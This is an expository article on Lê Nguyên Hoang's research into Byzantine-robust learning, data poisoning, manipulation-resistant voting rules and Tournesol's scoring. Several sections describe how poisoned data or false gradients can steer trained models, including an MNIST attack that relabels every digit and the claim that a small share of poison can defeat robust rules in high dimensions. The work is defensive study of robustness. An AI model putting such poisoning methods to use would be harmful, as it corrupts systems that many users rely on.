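# Lê Nguyên Hoang's research on Byzantine-robust learning and its place in Science4All's message on AI

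## Byzantine-robust learning and Hoang's path into it

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician and science communicator who runs Science4All, a French-language YouTube channel. He works on Byzantine-robust learning, the study of how to train a model on contributions from many machines or people when some may send false ones. On the channel, he argues that security against manipulation is the core of AI safety. Whether his research supports that view depends on what its theorems prove and assume. The field already had its basic problem and first solutions before he published in it.

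### Career

Hoang studied engineering at École Polytechnique in France and then completed a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal. In his thesis, *Conception bayésienne de mécanismes et quantification de l'équité appliquées à la construction* (Hoang, 2014), he applied mechanism design to personalised work schedules and looked for a way to measure their fairness. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give good outcomes even though each participant has private information and may misstate it. This subject is related to his later work because an employee who exaggerates a preference to get a better shift poses much the same problem as a user who exaggerates a rating.

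Hoang next held a postdoctoral position at MIT, around 2015 according to *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biography on his website. He then moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. DeepEnrich, a third-party profile site, dates his time there from August 2016 to July 2022. The speaker page of AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL, also gives 2016 as the start, but DeepEnrich is the only source for the end date.

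Descriptions of his job at EPFL vary. AMLD's page for the 2020 conference presents him as a science communicator, Télécom Paris describes the post as postdoctoral research, and SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang* describes him as both a researcher in the security of AI algorithms and a communicator of computer science. He seems to have done both at once. He looked after the computer science school's video channels and wrote research papers with its Distributed Computing Laboratory, which Rachid Guerraoui leads. He also wrote popular books with two members of that group, *Le fabuleux chantier* with El Mahdi El Mhamdi and *Turing à la plage* with Guerraoui.

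Before all of this, in April 2012, Hoang launched Science4All as a website where researchers would explain their work. Few of the friends who had promised articles wrote any, so he wrote them himself and gradually moved to video. The French channel has more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. He is also co-founder and president of Tournesol, a non-profit platform that recommends videos using combined scores from users' comparisons. DeepEnrich lists him as co-founder and chief executive of the security company Calicarpa from April 2023. Since 2026 he has been an assistant professor in Télécom Paris's cybersecurity and cryptography team, where his research includes how malicious actors can poison recommendation systems and AI agents.

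### Training a model on many machines

A machine learning model contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A gradient is another list of the same length, which says how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on some data. In shared training, a server and n workers repeat one round many times. The server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker draws a sample of its data, computes a gradient on it and sends that gradient back. The server averages the gradients and takes a small step:

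x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

Here x(t) stands for the parameters in round t, Vᵢ for the gradient from worker i, and γ for the size of the step.

One reason to work this way is scale. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, mention an image classifier that Google reportedly trained on 16,000 processors in 2012. Another reason is privacy, since the workers can be users' own devices, which send gradients but keep the data. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, lecture slides from late in his doctorate, El Mhamdi counts any source of gradients as a worker and gives a social media account as the example. By that definition, the theory also covers a recommendation system that learns from what its users click and post.

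The weak point is the average. Suppose eleven workers each report a number, ten of them 0 and the last one 11. The average is 1, even though every honest worker reported 0. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 0. If the last worker reports 11 million instead, the average rises to 1 million, but the median is still 0.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server adds up the vectors with fixed non-zero weights, a single false vector can make the result equal any target U. For the plain average, the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of all the other vectors. The attacker has to know what the others sent to hit U exactly, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. Without that knowledge, it can still wreck the training by sending a very large vector. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), written by another group in the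 same months, starts from the same weakness.

A robust aggregation rule combines the vectors in a way that limits how much a minority can change the result. Two such rules matter for Hoang's later work. The first is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reported vectors. The average minimizes the total *squared* distance instead, so more distant reports pull harder on it. With the geometric median, every report pulls equally hard at any distance, so a minority cannot drag the result arbitrarily far from the majority. In the example, the total distance from a point z between 0 and 11 is 10z + (11 − z), or 11 + 9z, which is smallest at z = 0.

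The clipped mean limits each report before averaging. The server fixes a centre and a radius, moves every report outside that radius back to its edge, and averages the results. With centre 0 and radius 1, the report of 11 shrinks to 1 and the result is 1/11, about 0.09. No single worker can move the result by more than 2/11, which is twice the radius divided by the number of workers. The rule also clips honest reports that lie far from the centre, and its accuracy depends on the choice of centre.

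### Why "Byzantine"

The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines carry out a task together. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published "The Byzantine Generals Problem", in which generals around a city must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software library for testing robust training, traces the word's use in machine learning to that paper. A Byzantine participant is a machine or user that may send anything, including lies coordinated with others. It need not be malicious; Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes and skewed data samples among the practical causes of Byzantine behavior.

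Distributed computing already had a remedy, state machine replication, in which several machines run the same computation and the correct ones outvote the rest. This suits the server, which does little work, but applying it to the workers would make them all process the same data, which defeats the purpose of having many. Agreement algorithms for vectors also existed, but the one Blanchard and colleagues considered needs computation that grows like n to the power d, where d is the number of parameters. That is tolerable for robots choosing a meeting point in three dimensions, but Blanchard and colleagues had in mind models with up to 160 billion parameters.

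### Krum

The Lausanne group's answer was Krum, a rule named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Peva Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer released it in March 2017.

The natural rule of keeping the one vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. If eight of ten workers are honest and report 0, one attacker can report 1,000 to pull the average of all the reports away from 0, and an accomplice can report 111, almost exactly the resulting average. The rule then selects the accomplice's vector, because the vector closest to the average has the smallest total squared distance to the others.

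Krum repairs this by ignoring whatever is far away. Let f be the number of Byzantine workers that the server wants to withstand. For each vector, the server measures the squared distance to every other vector, keeps only the n − f − 2 nearest, and adds those distances up. The sum is the vector's score. The server uses the vector with the lowest score for its step and discards the others. With ten workers and f = 2, each score covers six neighbours:

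| Report | Squared distance to all others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each honest worker) | 1,012,321 | 0 |
| 111 (accomplice) | 888,889 | 73,926 |
| 1,000 (attacker) | 8,790,321 | 5,790,321 |

The far-off report no longer helps the accomplice, because it is not among the accomplice's six nearest neighbours.

Real gradients are noisy, so a Byzantine vector will sometimes have the lowest score and be selected. The proof shows that the resulting harm is limited. An honest vector has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other vectors. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and lies farther away than every neighbour. Every distance in an honest vector's score is therefore no larger than its distance to another honest vector. A selected Byzantine vector has a score at least as low, so it must also lie close to the honest vectors.

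The argument holds only if 2f + 2 < n, so at most three of ten workers can be Byzantine. The honest gradients must also be accurate enough that their typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor η that depends on n and f, is less than the true gradient's length. For ten workers and f = 2, η is 6, so the distance must stay below a sixth of that length. Workers can reduce the distance by using larger samples, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a good model, and at some point the condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that the parameters reach a region where the error surface is "almost flat".

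Two assumptions matter for all the later work: the server is trustworthy, and all honest workers draw their data from the same source. The second is harder to accept because Krum uses only distances, so an honest worker with unusual data looks just like an attacker.

The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), argues that Krum was the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for this kind of training. In his slides, El Mhamdi credits "many other groups" with developing related solutions and improvements soon afterwards.

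### What followed, and where Hoang came in

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Sébastien Rouault showed that when a model has many parameters, an attacker can stay close enough to the honest vectors to pass a rule like Krum and still steer the training to a poor model. Their stricter rule, Bulyan, gives the attacker less leeway but needs at least 4f + 3 workers. A year later, in *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues built such rules into Google's TensorFlow software and measured how much they slowed training on 19 workers with no attack under way. Training took 19% longer with Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring gradients instead of keeping one, and 43% longer with Bulyan.

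They also tried one worker with corrupted data. Ordinary TensorFlow failed to learn, while the robust version trained about as well as if no data had been corrupted. This is good evidence that ordinary TensorFlow is vulnerable but poor evidence that the robust version is resilient. As El Mhamdi's slides concede, an experiment can prove that a system is vulnerable but can't prove that it is resilient.

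Hoang is not an author of any of these papers, and Krum's guarantees are not his results. The March 2017 text thanks him for "fruitful discussion and inputs", about seven months after he came to EPFL. In 2018 EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre, credited Krum and Bulyan to Guerraoui and colleagues. In 2020 he co-wrote "Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning" with El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Arsany Guirguis and Rouault, according to the reference list of *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025). He joined a programme that already had its definitions, its best-known algorithm and working software.

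### The field in 2025 and 2026

The systems of those years are no longer current, but the mathematics is still developing. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a 2023 primer from EPFL, said the field's principles were generally poorly understood. Two years later, *ByzFL* described the theory as mature.

Even so, Krum was not fully understood. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) scored each rule by its worst case, using the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that average. Lower scores are better. For ten workers, two of them Byzantine, their formulas imply that no rule can score below 0.33. Krum's score is between 1 and 7.8, and that of the Multi-Krum variant that averages eight vectors is between 1.3 and 4.4. Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum based on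 experiments, and its lower upper bound gives them a theoretical reason.

Bareilles and colleagues call their 2026 proof that Multi-Krum is robust the first. Damaskinos and colleagues had announced a proof of its resilience in 2019, and El Mhamdi co-authored both papers. The two claims are compatible only if the later one refers to the newer, stronger definition of robustness. But Bareilles and colleagues make a broader claim, that no theoretical guarantees were available before.

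Experiments lag behind the theorems. *ByzFL* notes that most results come from custom code, with assumptions, attacks and measures that vary between studies. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (September 2026), a survey of shared training in which participants keep their own data, reports the same problem and adds that this inconsistency makes it hard to tell which methods would matter in real use.

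## What a minority of liars can do to a trained model

Krum needs a trusted server and honest workers whose data all come from one source. Hoang and his co-authors drop both requirements in their machine learning papers, and find that liars then keep some influence whatever rule the honest participants use. That influence grows with the disagreement among honest participants and, for some simple models, with the number of parameters.

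### Learning without a trusted server

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021), which Hoang co-wrote, studies learning without a server. Each node (machine) keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, and exchanges vectors directly with the others. Up to f of the n nodes are Byzantine, and they can send different vectors to different nodes. Messages may take any length of time to arrive, so an honest node cannot tell a Byzantine node that sends nothing from an honest node on a slow connection.

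Without a server, the copies of the model can drift apart until a gradient computed for one copy is useless for another. Exact agreement would prevent this, but it is impossible when delays have no limit. A weaker condition, which the paper calls averaging agreement, is enough. Each honest node starts with a vector, and the largest distance between any two of these vectors is called the diameter. The honest nodes must finish with vectors that are within a chosen fraction of the diameter from one another, however small that fraction is. The average of these final vectors must also lie within C diameters of the average of the starting vectors. A smaller C means a more accurate result.

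The main theorem is that learning and averaging agreement are equivalent. Nodes that can solve averaging agreement can learn. In each round, they compute gradients on their own data, run averaging agreement on the gradients and take a step. They then run averaging agreement on the parameters, which brings their copies of the model closer together. Nodes that can learn can also average. If each node i has the error function ‖θ − xᵢ‖², the squared distance between the parameters θ and its starting vector xᵢ, then the parameters with the smallest total error are the average of the starting vectors. The constant C carries over almost unchanged in both directions, so any limit on averaging is also a limit on learning.

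Hoang, in *Distributed machine learning*, a set of EPFL lecture slides, gives a small example. Three honest nodes start with (0, 1, 3), (2, 3, 3) and (7, 2, 6), whose average is (3, 2, 4). A fourth node lies and sends (1, 6, 5). One robust rule, the trimmed mean, drops the f smallest and f largest numbers in each position and averages the rest. With f = 1 it gives (1.5, 2.5, 4):

| Position | Reports in order | Kept | Trimmed mean | Honest average |
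|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 7 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |

The plain average of all four vectors, (2.5, 3, 4.25), is closer to the honest average here because the lie is mild. If the liar sends 1,000 in the first position instead of 1, the plain average in that position rises to 252.25, while the trimmed mean is 4.5. Whatever the liar sends, the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest numbers in each position.

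One of the paper's two algorithms repeats this trimming over several exchanges and adds reliable broadcast, a protocol that stops a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes. This algorithm works with n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes, and no algorithm can work with fewer. The other algorithm, minimum-diameter averaging, needs n ≥ 6f + 1. Each node finds the most tightly packed group that leaves out f of the vectors it has received, and averages that group.

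The extra nodes allow a much stronger accuracy guarantee. With 10,000 honest nodes and 100 Byzantine ones, the paper's formulas guarantee an error of at most about 0.03 diameters for minimum-diameter averaging, and no algorithm could guarantee less than 0.02. The guarantee for trimming is 4 diameters, which is very weak, since every honest node's starting vector is already within one diameter of the average. But minimum-diameter averaging has to search for the tightest group of vectors, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of vectors.

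El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared the training speed of their two algorithms with that of plain averaging, using ten machines with f = 1. On ResNet image classifiers, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when all nodes drew on the same data source, and by almost three times as much when they did not. The trimming algorithm slowed training by a little more than a factor of ten, and differing data doubled that slowdown. These tests measured how much the protection slows training, while the case that it works depends on the proofs.

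### What disagreement costs

The theorem guarantees only that learning will reduce the length of the average gradient to about C times K, where K is a measure of heterogeneity: the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. If all honest nodes draw on the same data source, this limit disappears and the gradient can become as small as desired.

No rule can remove this minimum error. Suppose ten users each report a number between −1 and +1, and up to two of them may be lying. Eight report −1 and two report +1. If the two at +1 are the liars, the honest average is −1. If the liars are two of the users at −1, the honest users are six at −1 and two at +1, and their average is −0.5. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer to both. The two averages are 0.5 apart, so even the best answer, −0.75, is off by 0.25.

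El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, a survey that Hoang co-wrote, give the general form. Let all vectors lie within a radius Δ of zero, with n − f users at −Δ and f users at +Δ along some direction. The honest average is either −Δ or −Δ + 2fΔ/(n − f), so some error of at least

f / (n − f) · Δ

is unavoidable. For the ten users this is 2/8, or 0.25. As the liars approach half of the participants, the unavoidable error approaches the whole radius.

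If one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the survey's lower bound on the squared error is a million. This figure rests on the assumption that the radius grows like the square root of the number of parameters, which makes the radius a million here. The unavoidable error is only a thousandth of that radius, or 0.001 per parameter if spread evenly, so the bound is mild here. It becomes severe when liars are numerous or when honest people disagree strongly about what the model has to learn.

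Robust rules can also harm honest participants. In the example, the two users at +1 may be an honest minority, and a rule that discards outliers excludes them. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* lists this among its limitations and leaves the trade-off between inclusion and robustness to future work. The problem also appeared in a test with 1,000 participants whose image data differed, where Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and the plain average reached 86.6%.

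### Can false data do what false gradients do?

That test comes from Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a critique of the field's assumptions by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google. Published attacks assumed that an adversary controls up to 25% of participants. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with about a billion installations, that means 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reran the attacks with shares they considered realistic, on systems that used the plain average with no defence:

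| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of participants | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that shared training is highly robust in practice and that defences that need little computation, such as a cap on the length of each update, protect it as well as sophisticated rules do. This conclusion fits the false-data column better than the last column. A loss of ten percentage points is not small when one participant in ten thousand causes it. They also studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, whereas a propagandist would rather change a model's answers on a few subjects.

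A gradient attack requires control over what a device sends, but on most platforms users only supply data, and the company computes the gradients. If false data did much less harm than false gradients, the Byzantine theory would be about a threat that rarely occurs. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Hoang et al., 2022) proved that in one setting false data can do as much harm as false gradients.

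In this personalised learning setting, each user has a personal model, and there is also one global model. Training minimises each personal model's error on its user's data plus a penalty for its distance from the global model. The global model is the average of the personal models if the penalty is the squared distance, and their geometric median if it is the plain distance.

False data lead to some sequence of gradients, so a gradient attack can do anything that data poisoning can. The converse is harder to prove and relies on a "model attack", in which the attacker holds one false personal model fixed throughout training. If the gradients in a gradient attack converge, some fixed personal model has almost the same final effect on the global model. If the system can also learn any user's model from enough data, some dataset will make it learn that false one. Training on that dataset brings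 the global model almost to where the gradient attack would have put it, even though every gradient is computed correctly.

The proof requires convex losses, whose error surface has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. It also requires that enough honest data from a user will recover that user's preferred model, whatever the others submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this second condition holds for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and for logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability. The condition generally fails for neural networks, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so no single list of parameters is the preferred model. The theory can still cover a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed.

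Under these assumptions, the heterogeneity limit also applies to data poisoning. Even if liars can only submit data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 read as 0. With the squared-distance penalty, it took 2,000 poisoned data points, or 3.3% of the honest total, to make the global model do this. Some of the poisoned images had pixel values that no real image has, and it took far more poisoned images when they were restricted to valid values. When the plain-distance penalty replaced the squared one, the gradient attack behind the poisoning no longer took over the model.

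So the experiment is evidence against undefended averaging, and it is consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that a simple defence can help a great deal. It does not address their point about the number of attackers, since one attacker among eleven users is 9%. The reply to that point is that hijacking many phones is expensive, but fake accounts are cheap. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite the roughly 6 billion that Facebook reported removing in 2019. The Byzantine assumptions are therefore much more plausible for a recommendation system that learns from clicks than for a phone keyboard.

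### How far the equivalence reaches

Later work has extended the link to some settings and shown that it fails in others. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended it to neural networks in a worst-case scenario, where poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a model to random guessing. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, examined whether protection against false gradients is excessive when only data can be false. For a broad class of well-behaved losses, they proved that the best achievable training error is of the same order under both threats, growing with the share of liars and the square of the heterogeneity. A system that defends against false gradients, the stronger threat, therefore gives up little when only data can be false.

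Robust rules cannot always beat the plain average when attackers can falsify only labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the average's error is of the best possible order when honest data differ enough.

Data poisoning and Byzantine attacks also differ in their effect on generalisation, a model's performance on data it has not seen. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) measured instability, which is how much a trained model can change when a single honest training example changes. An unstable model may do well in training and badly on new data. For one robust rule with optimal training guarantees, data poisoning adds instability of order f/(n − f). Once Byzantine workers make up a third of the total, they add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)), which is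 larger. They can do more damage because they can watch the exchange and adapt, while a poisoner has to choose the data beforehand.

In simulations with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks did more damage than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. But when fewer than a third of the workers are attackers, nobody has proved that the gap is more than a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues also note that the 2022 equivalence covers only training without a robust aggregation rule. Its server does just add up the gradients, though the plain-distance penalty limits the length of each one. The equivalence is best read as a result about where an attacker can push a convex model, and it does not make the two threats interchangeable for every purpose.

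### Why more parameters can help the attacker

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) describes another source of weakness besides heterogeneity among honest users, one that remains even if every honest data point has a correct label. Hoang treated each data point as a worker. The training set has H honest points and P poisoned ones, the model has D parameters, and each round combines the points' gradients by the geometric median or the clipped mean.

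With a plain average, a single poisoned point can make any chosen model the outcome. Both robust rules prevent the poisoned points from moving the combined gradient arbitrarily far as long as they are a minority. Hoang proved that the model can be manipulated all the same once

D ≥ 169 · H² / P²

For any target model, there is then almost certainly a set of P poisoned points that makes the target a stationary point, where the combined gradient is zero and training stops. With one poisoned point for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters.

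The reason is that in a space with a large number of dimensions D, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√D. In linear and logistic regression, the gradient from a data point always lies along that point's feature vector, the list of numbers that describes it. If the features are random, a gradient computed from honest data is nearly perpendicular to the direction of a better model and points only very slightly towards it.

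Suppose the robust rule limits each point's pull to one unit. The sideways parts of the honest points' pulls largely cancel, and Hoang showed that what remains is at most 12/√D per point on average, where D is the number of parameters. Poisoned points need not be random, so each can pull with its full unit. With 1.69 million parameters, √D is 1,300. Even if we raise the bound to 13/√D to allow for chance, an honest point contributes only a hundredth of a unit on average, so one poisoned point can offset a hundred honest ones.

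The theorem applies only to linear and logistic regression with isotropic features, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Real images and text don't have this property. The theorem also requires the number of honest data points, H, to be at least 6,272 · D · ln D, which is about 150 billion for a model with D = 1.7 million parameters. The 1% figure therefore applies only to very large datasets. A variant of the proof covers smaller datasets but needs a higher proportion of poison, about 87 million poisoned points for a billion honest ones. Hoang proved that training would stop at the target if it arrived there, but not that it would get there from an ordinary starting point.

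His experiments suggest that much smaller systems are vulnerable too. He generated 5,000 honest data points and trained regressions on varying numbers of features, using the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as defences. As the number of features grew, the error first fell and then rose, until the trained model was worse than one with all its parameters at zero. Linear regression with the trimmed mean performed badly with only 2 poisoned points among 5,002. Simple classifiers for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, had the same U-shaped error curve with one poisoned input in each batch of 1,000.

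These runs injected false gradients directly. For regression with unrestricted features, this is a fair substitute for injecting false data, because any given gradient can be produced by some data point. For the image classifiers, it is not obvious that any real picture could produce the gradients used. Hoang also measured error on unseen data, where Boudou and colleagues found false gradients to be more harmful than false data. The image results are therefore better evidence about gradient attacks than about poisoned pictures.

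Hoang argues, only informally, that the threshold is higher for neural networks, roughly in proportion to the number of classes the network distinguishes, and he expects it to be higher still in practice. His intuition also implies that false labels alone are about √D times less harmful than data an attacker fully controls, which fits how well the plain average performs under label poisoning.

He also considers grouping data by source, so that each person or organisation contributes one combined gradient. An attacker would then need many accepted identities rather than many data points. An honest source with many data points would also pull more strongly in the right direction, and Hoang conjectures that the threshold rises in proportion to the number of points per source. This assumes that honest sources would label the same data the same way. Where they disagree, for example about what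 a platform should recommend, the heterogeneity limit applies again.

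## Voting rules that resist manipulation

When honest users disagree about what a platform should recommend, their data contain no single right answer for a robust rule to recover. Combining the data is then a vote, and a user who sincerely wants more climate videos can gain from exaggerating just as a troll farm can. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, therefore dropped the usual Byzantine assumption of an honest majority. They assumed that every user wants to pull the result towards a personal target, and studied how much a user can gain by misreporting that target. A rule is strategyproof if users gain nothing by misreporting.

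Hoang had already worked on this question in classical voting theory, in a 2017 paper on the randomised Condorcet system. This rule elects the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, and holds a weighted lottery when no such option exists. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, even voters who coordinate cannot gain by misreporting their preferences if the options can be placed along a line and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite.

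The median also resists manipulation when votes are points on a line. If a voter above the median exaggerates upwards, their vote stays above it and the median doesn't change. If they vote below it instead, they push the median further from their own preference. But video scores and model parameters have many dimensions, and the median can be generalised to many dimensions in more than one way.

### What a voter gains by exaggerating

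One generalisation is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes, but it is not strategyproof. Suppose one voter wants the point (0, 0), another wants a point very far to the right, and a third wants (0, 2). If all three vote honestly, the geometric median is about (0.58, 1), which is about 1.15 from the third voter's target. If the third voter reports (0, 3) instead, the result moves to about (0.87, 1.5), and the distance falls to 1.

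El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if, for every target t and every lie,

‖honest result − t‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖result after the lie − t‖

In the example, the voter gains a factor of 1.15 by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no value of α works for the geometric median in general, because for any chosen factor, some arrangement of votes lets one voter gain more than that. In their construction, the other votes lie almost on a line, so one voter can move the result easily along the line but barely across it. An honest voter whose target is off the line uses some of their pull in the direction where the result barely moves. By reporting a point closer to the line, they can use more of that pull along it. The gain is large only if the target is in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice.

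They also recovered a guarantee for large electorates, assuming that the other votes come independently from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. It limits the factor by which a voter can gain from lying, and the limit depends on how unevenly the result resists movement in different directions. If Λ is the ratio of the resistance in the stiffest direction to that in the loosest, the limit lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) and Λ. If Λ is 1, lying gains nothing. If Λ is 4, the limit is between 1.25 and 4, and if Λ is 100, it is at least 5.

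Λ is large when opinion is polarised, meaning that votes spread widely along one dimension and little along the others. A strategic voter then reports a position closer to the polarised dimension. If others do the same, the votes cluster more tightly around that dimension, and the incentive to vote this way grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this a vicious cycle that ends with voters ignoring everything except the most polarised issue. The guarantee weakens further if voters care most about that issue. Reducing each vote's pull along the polarised dimension would help, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues left open whether the right correction always exists and how to compute it.

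The coordinate-wise median, which takes an ordinary median in each dimension separately, resists strategic voting better than the geometric median. No single voter can gain by lying, although a coalition sometimes can. However, the result can lie outside the set of compromises between the voters. If three voters each want to give a whole budget to a different project, their votes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing, while the geometric median gives each project a third. This matters less for Tournesol, which combines scores one video at a time, because video scores do not have to add up to a fixed total.

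### Few scores on different scales

Both medians assume that every voter scores everything. On a video platform, nearly every user scores very few videos, and if only one account has rated a video, the median is that account's score. Voters also use scales differently, so a video's score can depend on whether harsh or generous people rated it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), which Hoang co-wrote, addressed both problems.

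Against malicious voters, they required that removing any one voter change each score by at most a chosen amount L. Their basic tool is a regularised median, the value z that minimises

z² / (2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + …

where the θs are the reported scores. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards zero, and each voter pulls against it with the same limited force. With L = 0.1, a lone voter who reports 1,000 produces a score of 0.1. It takes ten voters who all report 1 to bring the score up to 1.

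Their full algorithm, Mehestan, first puts voters on a common scale. Suppose everyone agrees that four videos are worth 0, 1, 3 and 7. Half of a large electorate scores the first three, and the other half scores the last three on a scale ten times as wide:

| Stage | Group 1 (videos 1, 2, 3) | Group 2 (videos 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported scores | 0, 1, 3 | 10, 30, 70 |
| Stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0, 0.33, 1 |
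| Rescaled | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Shifted | −0.125, 0.125, 0.625 | 0.125, 0.625, 1.625 |

After the stretch, the two groups' scores look identical although they are about different videos. Mehestan therefore compares voters on the videos they share. The gap between videos 2 and 3 is 0.67 in group 1 and 0.33 in group 2. For group 1, comparison with group 2 gives a scaling factor of 0.5 and comparison with other members of group 1 gives a factor of 1, so Mehestan multiplies group 1's scores by the average, 0.75. It likewise multiplies group 2's scores by 1.5. It calculates the shift in the same way, using differences instead of ratios. Finally, it takes the regularised median for each video.

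The results are −0.125, 0.125, 0.625 and 1.625, with gaps in the correct proportion of 1:2:4. Averaging straight after the stretch would have given gaps of 1:3:2, making the best video look much less exceptional than everyone thinks it is.

Liars could also attack the rescaling, so Mehestan computes those averages with a clipped mean. The clipping radius grows with the number of voters, so a few voters have little influence, while a large electorate gets the plain average. Each stage uses L/7 as its limit, so one voter's total effect across all stages stays below L.

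This protection requires many voters. Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan recovers a unanimous preference if every pair of voters has at least two videos in common that both scored differently, and if each video has more than

(8 / L) · (largest gap / smallest gap)²

voters. In the example the gaps are 7 and 1, so with L = 0.1 the formula gives 3,920 voters for every video. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan came close to the true preferences once voters scored enough items. When scores were very sparse it did worse than a simple median of stretched scores, because too few voters had items in common. A low L also helped against malicious voters, but these all submitted the same random scores, and a targeted attack would be a harder test.

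### From comparisons to scores

Tournesol avoids part of the scale problem by asking users to compare two videos instead of rating each one. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) worried that people would overuse the ends of a rating scale or mean different things by the same number. Tournesol then has to convert the comparisons into scores. The classical Bradley-Terry model does this for wins and losses, as in chess ratings, but Tournesol users move a slider with 21 positions to show how much better one video is.

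Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extended the model to such answers. Let r run from −1, for a strong preference for video B, to +1, for a strong preference for A. If the user's hidden scores for the videos are θ_A and θ_B, the probability of an answer r is proportional to

f(r) · exp(r · (θ_A − θ_B))

Here f describes the answers the user would give if the videos were equally good. On Tournesol, f is uniform, so in that case all answers are equally likely. The model computes the scores that best explain the user's comparisons, with a penalty of θ²/(2σ²) on each score to keep it near zero.

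Fageot and colleagues proved two guarantees. First, scores are monotonic, meaning that if a comparison becomes more favourable to a video, that user's score for it goes up. Second, adding or changing one comparison can move the user's list of scores by a distance of at most 4√2 · σ². Tournesol's settings amount to σ² = 50, so the limit is about 283. But a new user's first comparison, with the slider at the very end, gives the two videos +5 and −5, a movement of only about 7. The limit is too loose to offer much protection in itself, so Tournesol's security depends on how it combines users' scores.

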